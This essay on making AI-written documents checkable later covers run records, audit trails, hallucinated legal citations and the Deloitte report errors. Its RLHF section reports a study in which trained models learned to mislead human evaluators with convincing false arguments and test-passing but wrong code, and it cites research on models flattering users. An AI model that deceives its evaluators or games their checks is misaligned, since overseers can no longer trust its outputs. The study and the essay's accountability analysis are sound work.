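# Auditability After the Fact: Making AI Outputs Checkable Later

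## What it means for an AI output to be checkable later

A piece of work is auditable if someone who took no part in making it can later establish how it came about and whether it is correct. The idea is old in accounting and law. It matters for AI because AI systems now help write police reports, court filings, financial statements, clinical documents and official studies, and their text usually reads well whether or not it is true. An inspector, opposing lawyer or investigator may examine such a document years later, with a specific doubt and no access to the people who produced it. What they can find out depends mostly on what someone kept or built in when the document was made.

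Most of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To write a report, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the report is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different reports. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, point out that by default these numbers carry no link back to the training data. A reader therefore can't look inside the model to find the source of a fact it generates from its weights.

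Retrieval and tool calls both bring in outside material. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. In a tool call, the model generates a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a sum; other software carries it out and adds the result to the input. Both help with checking because the material enters at a known moment and the operator can save a copy. Someone has to save it, because input of this kind leaves the model's weights unchanged, as Hohensinner and colleagues also note, so the model itself retains nothing from the run.

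### A sentence from a bank

Imagine a bank that uses such a system to help write its quarterly risk report. The report contains this sentence:

> Overdue loans rose from 3.1% to 3.8% of the book in the third quarter, mainly in commercial property.

The sentence is correct. The book, meaning all the bank's outstanding loans, stood at 2,000 million in both quarters. Overdue loans rose from 62 million to 76 million, and commercial property accounted for 9 million of the 14 million increase.

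Several different processes could have produced the same sentence. A tool call may have added up the overdue loans in the ledger and divided by the total loan book. Retrieval may have found an early draft whose provisional figures happened to match. An analyst may have typed over the model's number. Or the model may have had no source and generated percentages of the size that sentences like this one usually contain. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the page, because a model's fluency comes from its training on text in general and doesn't depend on the ledger. In every case the sentence is plausible, meaning that it looks likely to be right to someone who hasn't checked it against anything else.

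### Auditability and its neighbours

Writers on AI often define auditability for whole systems. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe it as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. A later check on a document covers only a single output, which can be wrong even if the system passed its assessment. For both systems and single outputs, people tend to confuse auditability with accuracy, transparency and explainability, though each can occur without the others.

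An AI output can be accurate, meaning that it agrees with the facts, without being checkable later. An analyst at a bank could type the right figures into a chatbot, paste a correct sentence from its reply into a report and close the window. Nobody could later establish where the sentence came from.

Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A developer might publish a model's code, weights and training data in full, but an investigator could not learn from them which version the bank ran in October, or on what input.

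Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system behaves or reaches a result. *AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives a hypothetical example. A tool flags unusual accounting entries and shows which features made each one stand out. Some of the flagged entries have values that are unusual for their descriptions. The audit team finds that those values are correct, and that other entries, which the tool did not flag, have the wrong descriptions. The explanation was a fair account of the tool's behaviour, but the tool had flagged the wrong entries. If the team had kept no data from the run, it would have had little besides the explanation to go on.

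An output can also be auditable without having any of the other properties. Suppose the bank uses a closed commercial model that nobody outside the vendor can inspect, and the sentence gives 3.6% by mistake. If the bank kept the model's input, an auditor can find the ledger extract in it and see that it dates from before the end of the quarter and shows 72 million overdue. The check works even though the figure is wrong and the auditor cannot inspect the model. Verma and colleagues hold that auditability does not require a transparent or explainable system, although both qualities make an audit easier.

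Here, "auditor" means the person who checks an output later and took no part in making it. The reviewer is a different person, who checks and signs the output before anyone uses it.

### The reader with no earlier connection

Financial auditing long ago had to turn this property into a working rule. Auditors keep a file of working papers on each company audit, and inspectors later check their work by reading the file. In the United States, the inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rule in *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation. The file must hold enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand which procedures the team carried out, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained, and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it,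 and when each did so.

According to an appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the board adapted the test from a rule of the US General Accounting Office, whose staff had long reviewed government audits in which they had no part. Some of those who commented on the draft wanted the imagined reader to be a partner with many years of experience. The board instead chose someone with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. This choice affects how much the file must contain, since a reader who already knows more needs less written down.

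The board also had to decide how to treat a gap in the file. Its draft borrowed a California rule under which missing documentation creates a rebuttable presumption that the work was not done. Commenters worried that courts elsewhere would adopt this presumption, so the board dropped the phrase but kept most of its effect. A firm with a gap must produce persuasive other evidence that it did the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The file must also include any information on significant issues that contradicts the final conclusion, but it does not have to record every conversation or provisional view.

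The test also applies to AI work, but "who did the work" is harder to answer. It used to mean a person whom an inspector could question, and now it includes a model, its version, and whoever prompted it. The FRC guidance accordingly suggests noting the version and the prompts on the audit file, among other things. But it adds that a firm may reasonably document less about a research tool if staff check all its outputs against the cited sources. When good evidence lets someone check a result without knowing how it was produced, there is less need to record how it was produced.

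### From audit files to computer systems

Computer scientists met the same problem in automated decisions about visas, loans and tax audits. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argued that publishing the source code, a popular remedy, was often neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a lottery program might give every entrant a random number and let the lowest numbers win. Even if the code is public and flawless, nobody can check the draw, because a rerun yields different numbers. The operator could have run the program repeatedly and announced a run in which a relative won. Publishing the logs doesn't solve this either, because without the code, the inputs and the full operating environment, nothing guarantees that the logs reflect what the program did.

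What Kroll and colleagues wanted was procedural regularity, the assurance that each decision followed an announced rule, consistently applied. They broke it into conditions that a designer can build for:

- The same rule decides every case.
- The operator fixes and records the rule before knowing whom it will affect.
- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

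They argued that all this has to be part of the design, because the tools available while building a system are far more powerful than those that can be added afterwards. They also told programmers not to wait for a complete specification. Legislators often leave statutes vague on purpose and courts settle the meaning in later disputes, so a system should be open to review on questions that nobody had raised when it was built.

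Proponents of procedural regularity acknowledge that an agency can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. Kim (2017) pressed this point in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes that technical constraints on the code can't reach. Written reports pose a more basic difficulty. There is no announced rule for "write a paragraph on credit risk", so there is little to check for consistent application. The lottery operator's trick, however, works just as well with reports. An analyst can regenerate a paragraph until it has the tone that management prefers, and the finished report will show no sign of the discarded versions.

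In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A judge reviewing such a decision generally asks whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. For example, she may check that the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that a court could review much of what a machine-learning system does without an explanation of how the model works, provided that people kept suitable records of the human and technical steps around it. They call a process with such records reviewable, and their analysis covers the decision to acquire a system, its construction and use, and any later investigation.

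Cobbe and colleagues' insistence on recording what actually occurs is probably their most useful point for AI-written documents. Daily practice comes to differ from written procedures, so a manual that tells analysts to check every figure is not evidence that anyone checked a particular one. They are equally firm that keeping everything is a mistake, because it takes vast storage, exposes personal data and can leave an investigator with too much to sift. They think records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will need them. This is sensible but hard to do, because someone has to guess what a future dispute will be about. They also warn that an incomplete record can make the fault appear to lie in the wrong place.

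Ojewale and Suresh (2026) have since applied this kind of record-keeping to language models in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. An audit trail records events across many outputs in time order, with who or what caused each one. Theirs combines technical events, such as deployments, with approvals and waivers. The run record is the counterpart for a single output. It contains everything an organisation keeps about how that output was made, from the input to the final approval.

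### Six questions about one sentence

A factual report must be correct, which is something judicial review mostly does not examine. The bank's figure of 3.8% for overdue loans could be wrong even if the process that produced it was proper. An inspector who reads the report two years later may therefore want to check how the figure was produced, whether it is correct, or both.

| Question | What the bare sentence leaves open |
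|---|---|
| What did the system produce? | Whether the words are the model's or an analyst's, and how many other versions there were |
| From what? | Which ledger extract, of what date, and whether "overdue" means one day late or ninety |
| Which system produced it? | Which model, version and settings, or whether a model had any part in it |
| Is the record intact? | Whether the file on the inspector's screen matches the one the bank's directors received |
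| Is each claim true? | Whether the percentages, the quarter and the remark on commercial property are right |
| Who approved it? | Who signed, and whether that person compared the figures with the ledger |

To trace the sentence to its origin, the inspector needs its provenance, the chain from a statement back to the data, documents and steps behind it. She also needs to check whether those sources support the sentence. A source supports a claim if a reader can conclude from it that the claim is true, and even a genuine source may not contain enough information for that. For example, a ledger summary with 62 million and 76 million overdue shows a rise, but she also needs the size of the book, 2,000 million, to confirm the percentages: 62 ÷ 2,000 = 3.1%, and 76 ÷ 2,000 = 3.8%.

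The overdue share depends on the size of the loan book as well as the amount overdue. If overdue loans had stayed at 62 million while the book shrank to about 1,630 million, the share would also have risen from 3.1% to 3.8%. "Mainly in commercial property" is true of the increase, where commercial property accounts for 9 of the 14 million, or about 64%, but these figures don't show whether it is also true of the whole 76 million.

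Other questions need other kinds of evidence. It is easiest to show that a record is intact if it is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not prevented. Organisations often use a hash for this, a short fixed-length code computed from a file that changes if the file changes in any way. To learn which system ran, the inspector might try a replay, running the same model again on the recorded input to see whether it produces the same output. Or she might look for an attestation, a signed statement by hardware or software about which program or model ran. She may also find a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models generate before an answer, and will have to decide whether it is evidence of anything. An approval signature identifies someone to hold responsible (in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, the firm and the partner in charge keep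 full responsibility for the quality of an audit), but it doesn't show what that person looked at.

Some of these answers depend on others. Kroll and colleagues observe that if nobody can determine whether a particular algorithm made a decision, verifying that algorithm's properties is useless. Likewise, a record that someone could have rewritten unnoticed is weak evidence about everything in it. Whether a statement is true can partly be checked without such records. With the loan ledger, the inspector can recompute 3.8% even if the bank kept nothing about the model. If she gets 3.6% instead, she knows that the sentence and the ledger disagree, but without a run record she cannot tell whether the model garbled the figure, retrieval brought up an old extract, or an analyst changed the number. The bank may also have corrected the ledger afterwards, in which case the sentence matched it when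 it was written.

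## Why a plausible output is not evidence

A feature of a text is evidence that the text is true only if false texts are less likely to have that feature. Polish used to be reasonably good evidence, because details took a human writer some work. Someone who cites pages 47 to 49 of a book has usually opened the book. A language model generates an invented page range as easily as a real one, so a reader can infer much less from the detail.

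Two stages of training weaken the link between how plausible a statement looks and whether it is true. Developers first train the model to produce likely text, then usually train it further to produce text that people approve of.

### Likely text

A likely answer is often true. A model's training text gives the boiling point of water thousands of times, mostly correctly, so the likeliest continuation is also the right one. But the training text can't include the share of a bank's loans that were overdue in a quarter that ended last week, so a likely percentage may be wrong. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee quotes a lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, described generative AI as designed "to produce coherent text rather than the 'right' answer".

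Legal citations are especially prone to invented results, which lawyers call hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a public database of such incidents, explained in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that every citation follows the same format, so a model can fill it in with names and numbers that belong to no case. He added that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

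Asking the model for more detail does not verify its output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the full opinions. ChatGPT had generated those copies too, and they contained more false citations.

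### Training on approval

The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a set of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. This rewards correct outputs when raters can tell which ones are correct, but otherwise it rewards whatever convinces the raters.

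*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with nobody trying to make the model deceptive. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a given problem.

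They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten evaluators for the programs were students with experience in the programming language, who had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

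Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised the evaluators' approval but barely changed how often the model was right. This held in all three set-ups, which differed in what the training rewarded.

| What the training rewarded | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that score well with a model of careful raters | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
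| Answers that score well with a model of public chatbot votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Each question in the first set-up had only two options, so the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. Laziness doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

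The kind of mistake changed after RLHF. Before it, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or used made-up evidence that was irrelevant to the question. Afterwards the arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence was relevant. In one case, an evaluator cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that programmers look for first. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though it often failed the evaluator's first test.

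These models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators had limited time. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more capable evaluators would have done better. They did test rewarding the model for being correct instead of for seeming correct. It became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding the approval of people who can't fully check the output, rather than from this type of training itself. Developers can avoid the problem for code by having software run a full set of tests, but it's much harder to see what could automatically score a paragraph on credit risk.

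Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models for a 2026 paper in *Science*, which *Flatter Me*, from the newsletter misaligned bits, summarises. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. The study measured flattery, not factual errors, but it suggests that giving people answers they like is still common in newer systems.

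### What a review by eye leaves behind

Organisations usually have someone read an AI-written document before they use it. Suppose a bank's report contains 1,000 factual statements, of which 50 are false. Half of the false ones look odd, for example a share of loans above 100%. The other half look just like true statements. A reviewer reads the report and goes by plausibility:

| | Odd-looking errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
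|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Caught | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| Left | 2 | 22 | 24 |

She has removed just over half of the errors, which is useful. But the share of errors that are plausible has risen from 50% to 92%, because she mostly removed the ones that were easiest to see.

An auditor who finds the report plausible two years later learns almost nothing from that, because the reviewer has already deleted most of the false statements that looked implausible. Assume that all 950 true statements look plausible and that the reviewer deletes every false statement she catches. Before the review, 5% of all statements were false, compared with 25 of the 975 plausible-looking ones (2.6%), so a plausible-looking statement was about half as likely to be false as the average statement. After the review, 24 of the remaining 974 statements are false (2.5%), as are 22 of the 972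 plausible-looking ones (2.3%).

A second reviewer with the same habits would catch 92% of the odd errors and 12% of the plausible ones, so she would find four or five errors, compared with her colleague's 26. If the bank measured quality by the number of errors found, it would conclude that the report had improved by more than 80%, when the true number of errors had fallen by 52%. She might find even fewer than four, because people with similar knowledge tend to miss the same errors.

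Better models don't necessarily solve this. Suppose the bank switches to one that makes 25 errors instead of 50, but 20 of them are plausible and only 5 are odd. At the same catch rates, the reviewer finds 7 and misses 18. Halving the model's errors therefore reduces the errors in the final report by only a quarter. Comparing the output with the ledger works equally well on both kinds of error because it doesn't depend on how a sentence reads. If the comparison caught 90% of each kind, 5 of the original 50 errors would remain.

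A similar case occurred in Louisiana in 2026. As The Straits Times reported, a law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. They may have been left over from the first draft or been introduced with the corrections, and one would need the saved drafts to know which.

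### Helpful answers and their sources

Citations at least make an answer look checkable. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four search services that answered in prose with links to web pages. Their 34 annotators rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed before comparing its sentences with the linked pages.

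On first impression, the answers scored 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, but the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures date from early 2023, so they are weak evidence about current products. Citation accuracy measurements for newer research tools belong with the methods for linking claims to sources.

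The more lasting result is that services with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) but the lowest usefulness rating (4.34), while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) but the highest rating (4.62). Across the four services, the correlation between the two measures was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

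A correlation over four points is fragile, though, and this one weakens to about −0.8 over three points when Bing Chat is excluded. It also compares whole services, so it doesn't show that the less helpful of two answers from the same service is the better supported one. Liu and colleagues offer a fairly mundane explanation for it. Bing Chat tended to copy from its sources, which keeps citations accurate even when the copied passage doesn't answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it returned accurate, well-cited sentences about biological evolution. A service that strays further from its sources can more easily write something that seems relevant. Still, people who rated answers before looking at the sources gave the highest ratings to the service with the worst citations, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to which citations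 to trust.

### Invented cases in court

The largest body of field evidence comes from litigation. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the total in Charlotin's database at 719 decisions in January. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about as much between January and May as between May and October, when it added about five decisions a day.

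The pace may therefore have levelled off during 2026, while the total keeps climbing. Vaquill's count shows no decline among American lawyers, who account for 207 entries from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far.

Both numbers include only what someone caught. A case enters the database when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use remained an allegation. Someone first had to look up the citation, the judge had to discuss it in a decision, and Charlotin had to hear about that decision. He notes that the wider set of fake citations lies outside the database. Social Science Space concludes from this that the known cases are a tiny fraction of American litigation and that the undetected ones make the problem dangerous. Both conclusions seem right, though the database can't show how many cases go undetected.

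The British figures need similar care because Lee's list includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee had counted 76 cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). He writes that when he covered the first case, in February 2025, he expected better technology to have largely ended the problem by now.

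Courts are probably among the better places for catching such errors. Anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, and the other side has a reason to look. Few people have as strong a reason to check a clinical summary or a bank's risk report. Even in court, the origin of an error often stays unclear. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

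### A government report with invented books

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist sent the department a list of errors in the report. The department later released correspondence that includes the list.

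The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with publisher, year and page numbers. She confirmed that neither existed. But she had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law, so an informed reader might expect her to have published books like these. A third work, by another author, also appeared not to exist.

The fourth item was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to justify software design principles, but according to the journalist's enquiry, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits. A reviewer who checked only that Carney had published an article in that journal that year would have accepted the citation.

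Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report attributed invented material to his own colleagues. He caught them through knowledge from outside the report rather than by reading it closely.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. Staff had given AI tools the source list and draft citations and instructed them to complete the citations in the required style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and Paoli (2025) reported that the published version contained a fabricated quotation from a judgment. Formatting references sounds like a low-risk use of a language model, so a manager deciding what to check most closely might well have skipped it.

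In the same letter, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it, and that this corrected some errors but not all. A later review found more. Yet in its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are consistent if a review took place but fell short of the firm's policy. To tell whether that happened, an outsider would need a record of who compared which citation with which source.

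The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be right, since a conclusion can be true even when its references are bad, but the reader is left without the support those references were meant to provide.

### When a good average might be enough

A hospital laboratory calibrates its analyser, runs samples with known values through it and relies on the measured error rate, so nobody asks it to prove each sodium reading separately. If someone tested a report-writing system just as carefully and found one false statement in a thousand, the fact that a statement came from that system would be good evidence that it was true. Providing evidence for each statement costs money. Human writers also make mistakes, often at rates nobody has measured, and it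 seems perverse to demand more proof from the more accurate of two writers.

This is a strong argument because it rests on measurement rather than plausibility, but it needs an actual measurement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents. In beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin concludes that most of the vendors he tracked overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. The testing method also matters, because testers who judge outputs by reading them will undercount the errors that reviewers miss.

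Even a sound measurement holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. A sodium analyser receives similar samples every day, while a report-writing system may get a routine quarter followed by a merger or a new definition of "overdue". In the study by Liu and colleagues, cited pages fully supported 63.4% of sentences when the question had a short factual answer, and 44.3% when it was an open-ended essay question. The average error rate can also change with the mix of inputs, even if the system stays the same. If a system gets 1% of routine statements and 10% of unusual ones wrong, and a tenth of statements are unusual, its overall error rate is 1.9%. In a crisis, when half are unusual, the rate is 5.5%.

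Errors also cluster. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 100 statements each, and 1% of all the statements are false. If the errors fall at random, most reports contain no more than two. But if the errors come from a shared cause, such as an outdated ledger extract, they may all sit in 20 reports with 50 errors each. The overall error rate is still 1%, but those 20 reports are useless. Their figures may even agree with one another, because they share a source. Clustering also makes the average harder to measure. An evaluator who picked 50 of these 1,000 reports at random and checked every statement would have more than a one in three chance of finding no errors.

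The burden may also fall more heavily on some people than on others. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found that people without a lawyer account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Many of those who bear the consequences therefore had little means of checking what the tool gave them, though the finding doesn't establish that people without a lawyer make errors at a higher rate.

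The argument from a low error rate is weakest for a person harmed by a wrong report. Suppose a police force uses AI to write 100,000 reports a year, and one in a thousand contains a serious error. That may well be better than its officers managed unaided, and a good reason to adopt the system, but 100 people a year would still have a seriously wrong report written about them. If one of them challenges her report, the error rate alone makes it 99.9% likely to be right, the same as every other report. Nor can anyone check the report by repeating the arrest it describes, as a doctor can usually check a doubtful sodium reading by taking another sample.

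The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the *LeTennier* appeal, in which one side's papers contained 23 fake citations. Their lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court was unimpressed and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fabrications. The 90% figure might have been useful for choosing a research tool for an office where someone would open every case before relying on it.

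## What to record while the output is being made

A dispute over one report needs evidence about that report, because an error rate only describes the system as a whole. Much of this evidence exists only briefly, since the software around the model usually discards its working data unless someone configures it to keep them, and the ledgers and policies behind the report keep changing. An organisation therefore has to collect the evidence while the system is producing the report.

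### Why a saved prompt and answer are not enough

The record should include the output and the full input, because the analyst may type only a small part of what the model receives. Suppose the bank's analyst types "Draft the paragraph on overdue loans for the third-quarter report". Before the request reaches the model, the bank's software adds two pages of standing instructions, a passage from the credit policy and the result of a ledger query. The model might receive 2,000 words, of which the analyst typed ten. An inspector who has only those ten words and the finished paragraph can't tell whether the 3.8% figure came from the ledger, came from an old draft or had no source.

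A saved conversation can also change later. In its *Product Release Notes* (2025), Arizona State University reported fixing a chat display fault in the AI platform it runs for staff and students. When a user switched models partway through a conversation, the older messages changed to show the new model's name, so anyone who later checked which model had written them would have seen the wrong one.

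Even purpose-built logs have had this problem. Axon, which sells body cameras and evidence software to police forces, keeps a log of actions on each case. Axon (2025) reported in its September release notes that renaming a case had altered old entries in that log. The company has since stopped renaming from changing entries, but the original titles are available only for events recorded after the fix.

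Both faults probably occurred because the software looked up the current name each time someone opened the page, instead of storing the name used at the time. A run record needs copies of the values themselves, made when each step happens.

### The fields of a run record

The record starts with the full input, exactly as the model received it, including the standing instructions, which the user may never see. These instructions help show whether anyone steered the result. An inspector who knows that the bank told the model to keep the tone reassuring will read a mild paragraph on credit risk differently. The bank can save only the name of an instruction template if it also keeps every old version.

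The record also needs the model's exact version and settings. Vendors often release successive versions under one product name, so "the bank's AI assistant" doesn't identify the version used. The settings include how much chance enters the choice of words, how long the output may be and which tools the model may call. These details matter when someone needs to find out which reports a faulty version affected, or when an auditor wants to attempt a replay. Ojewale and Suresh want organisations to preserve enough to tell when a change in the set-up could explain a change in the output, but not every minor setting.

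The record should include retrieved documents as they stood when the output was made. Suppose the bank's policy defined a loan as overdue after 90 days, and a year later the bank changed this to 30. An inspector who follows a saved link will find the new definition, and a correct figure for overdue loans will look too low. The bank should save the passages the software gave to the model, along with the version of each document they came from.

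The bank needs both the request and the result of each tool call. The request shows what the software looked up, for example whether the query left out loans that the bank had already written off. The bank needs the saved result because rerunning the query two years later may return different data if someone has corrected the ledger since. Failed calls are worth keeping too. If the query timed out and the model still generated a percentage, the record shows that the percentage didn't come from that query.

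Saving a copy of the first AI draft before anyone edits it lets a reviewer tell the model's words from the staff's. If an analyst generated four drafts and used the last, the other three belong in the record too, because choosing among them is a human decision.

The first draft and the final text show the total change, but not who made it. Suppose the draft has 3.8% and the published report has 3.6%. An analyst may have mistyped the number, or a manager may have wanted a lower one. If the record lists each edit separately, with the editor's name, the time, and the text before and after, the inspector at least knows whom to ask.

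An approval has to refer to one exact text. A signature on "the third-quarter report" proves little if someone changed a sentence the next morning. If the bank stores the hash of the approved file with the signer's name and the time, the inspector can check whether the published version is the one the signer approved.

### The bank's record, filled in

With invented but typical entries, the run record for the sentence on overdue loans might look like this:

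| Field | Entry | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and input | Standing instructions, version 12, in full. Request of 14 October, 10:02, in the analyst's words | Did anyone ask for a particular tone or conclusion? |
| Model and settings | The vendor's full version name. Low randomness. Ledger query allowed | Does a fault found later in one version affect this report? |
| Retrieved documents | Credit policy, version 7, the passage that defines "overdue" as 90 days late | What did "overdue" mean that October? |
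| Tool call and result | Query on the ledger extract of 10 October. Overdue: 62 million, then 76 million. Book: 2,000 million both times. Overdue in commercial property: 21 million, then 30 million | Where could the figures have come from? |
| First AI draft | "Overdue loans rose from 3.1% to 3.8% of the book in the third quarter, driven by weakness in commercial property." | Which words are the model's? |
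| Human edits | 10:41, the analyst replaced "driven by weakness in" with "mainly in" | Who changed the text, and how? |
| Approval | 15 October, 16:20, the head of credit risk, with the hash of the approved file | Who accepted this exact wording? |

This record rules out most of the ways the published sentence could have arisen. The percentages were already in the first draft, so the analyst didn't type them. The ledger figures were in the input before the model generated the sentence, and they give the same percentages.

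The record shows that the model had the ledger figures available, but not that it used them. If retrieval had also returned an old draft containing 3.8%, the inspector could not tell which of the two the figure came from. This hardly matters when the figure matches the ledger, and if the figure were wrong, she would at least have a short list of possible sources.

The tool result also shows what the totals alone could not, that commercial property accounts for 30 of the 76 million overdue, or 39%. "Mainly in commercial property" is therefore true of the increase but not of the total. The edit introduced this ambiguity, since the model's "driven by" could only refer to the increase. The edit also removed a claim about weakness in the sector that nothing in the recorded material supports.

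Storing such a record is cheap. At one megabyte per run, a generous estimate for text, 100,000 runs a year take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. It costs more to write the code that captures every field and to protect the new collection of sensitive material.

### Connecting one run to the history of the system

A run record can name a model version without showing whether anyone had approved that version for risk reports. The approval happened once, perhaps months earlier, and covers thousands of runs, so it belongs in the audit trail, which records events across many outputs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, proposes a three-layer design for such a trail.

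The lowest layer captures events. Small pieces of code, which the paper calls emitters, attach to software the organisation already uses. Each one writes an entry when, for example, a training run ends, a test returns a result, a new version goes live, an instruction template changes or an incident occurs. People add their own entries when they approve a model, waive a rule for a limited time or declare that testing is complete. These entries record the decision's owner, reason, scope and any conditions.

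The next layer stores the entries in order and links them with a chain of hashes, so that later changes can be detected. Every entry has the same core fields: an entry number, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A free-form field holds further details. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any launch.

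The top layer is for investigators. Because the entries share identifiers, an investigator can list every entry for one deployment in time order, compare two versions, or check whether a change was approved before it was made.

Ojewale and Suresh apply the design to a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice and later learns that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit his income. With the trail, the bank can establish which version was running, which instructions and settings applied, and who had approved the launch. They acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

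To protect privacy and save space, an audit trail may record each chatbot request only as hashes and a shortened summary, with a pointer to fuller logs that fewer people can open. A hash can confirm that an exact copy matches the original text, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it. If a bank deletes the fuller logs after 90 days and a customer complains in month six, the bank can't recover the conversation from the trail. To let someone check a single document later, the run record has to include its full text.

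Model vendors are often unwilling to share their logs. The paper proposes that the vendor publish a signed reference to a log entry, with a few harmless fields such as the model version. The bank's auditor could then confirm which vendor entry a run refers to without seeing the vendor's data.

Ojewale and Suresh built part of this as a small Python library. It includes a hook for common training software, another for a web service, a command-line tool for approvals and a function that checks the chain. They call it a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that the technical side takes little code. The bank scenario and a similar one about a clinic are walk-throughs on paper, so they don't show whether investigators in a real dispute would find what they needed.

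### One vocabulary for retrieval and data work

The bank's sentence is based on a retrieved policy and a calculation over the ledger. Different software usually handles these two steps and logs them separately, so an inspector has to match up the logs by hand. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes another small Python library that puts both steps into one record. The library builds on Ojewale and Suresh's work, but starts with a single conclusion that an auditor wants to check and returns the evidence for it in order.

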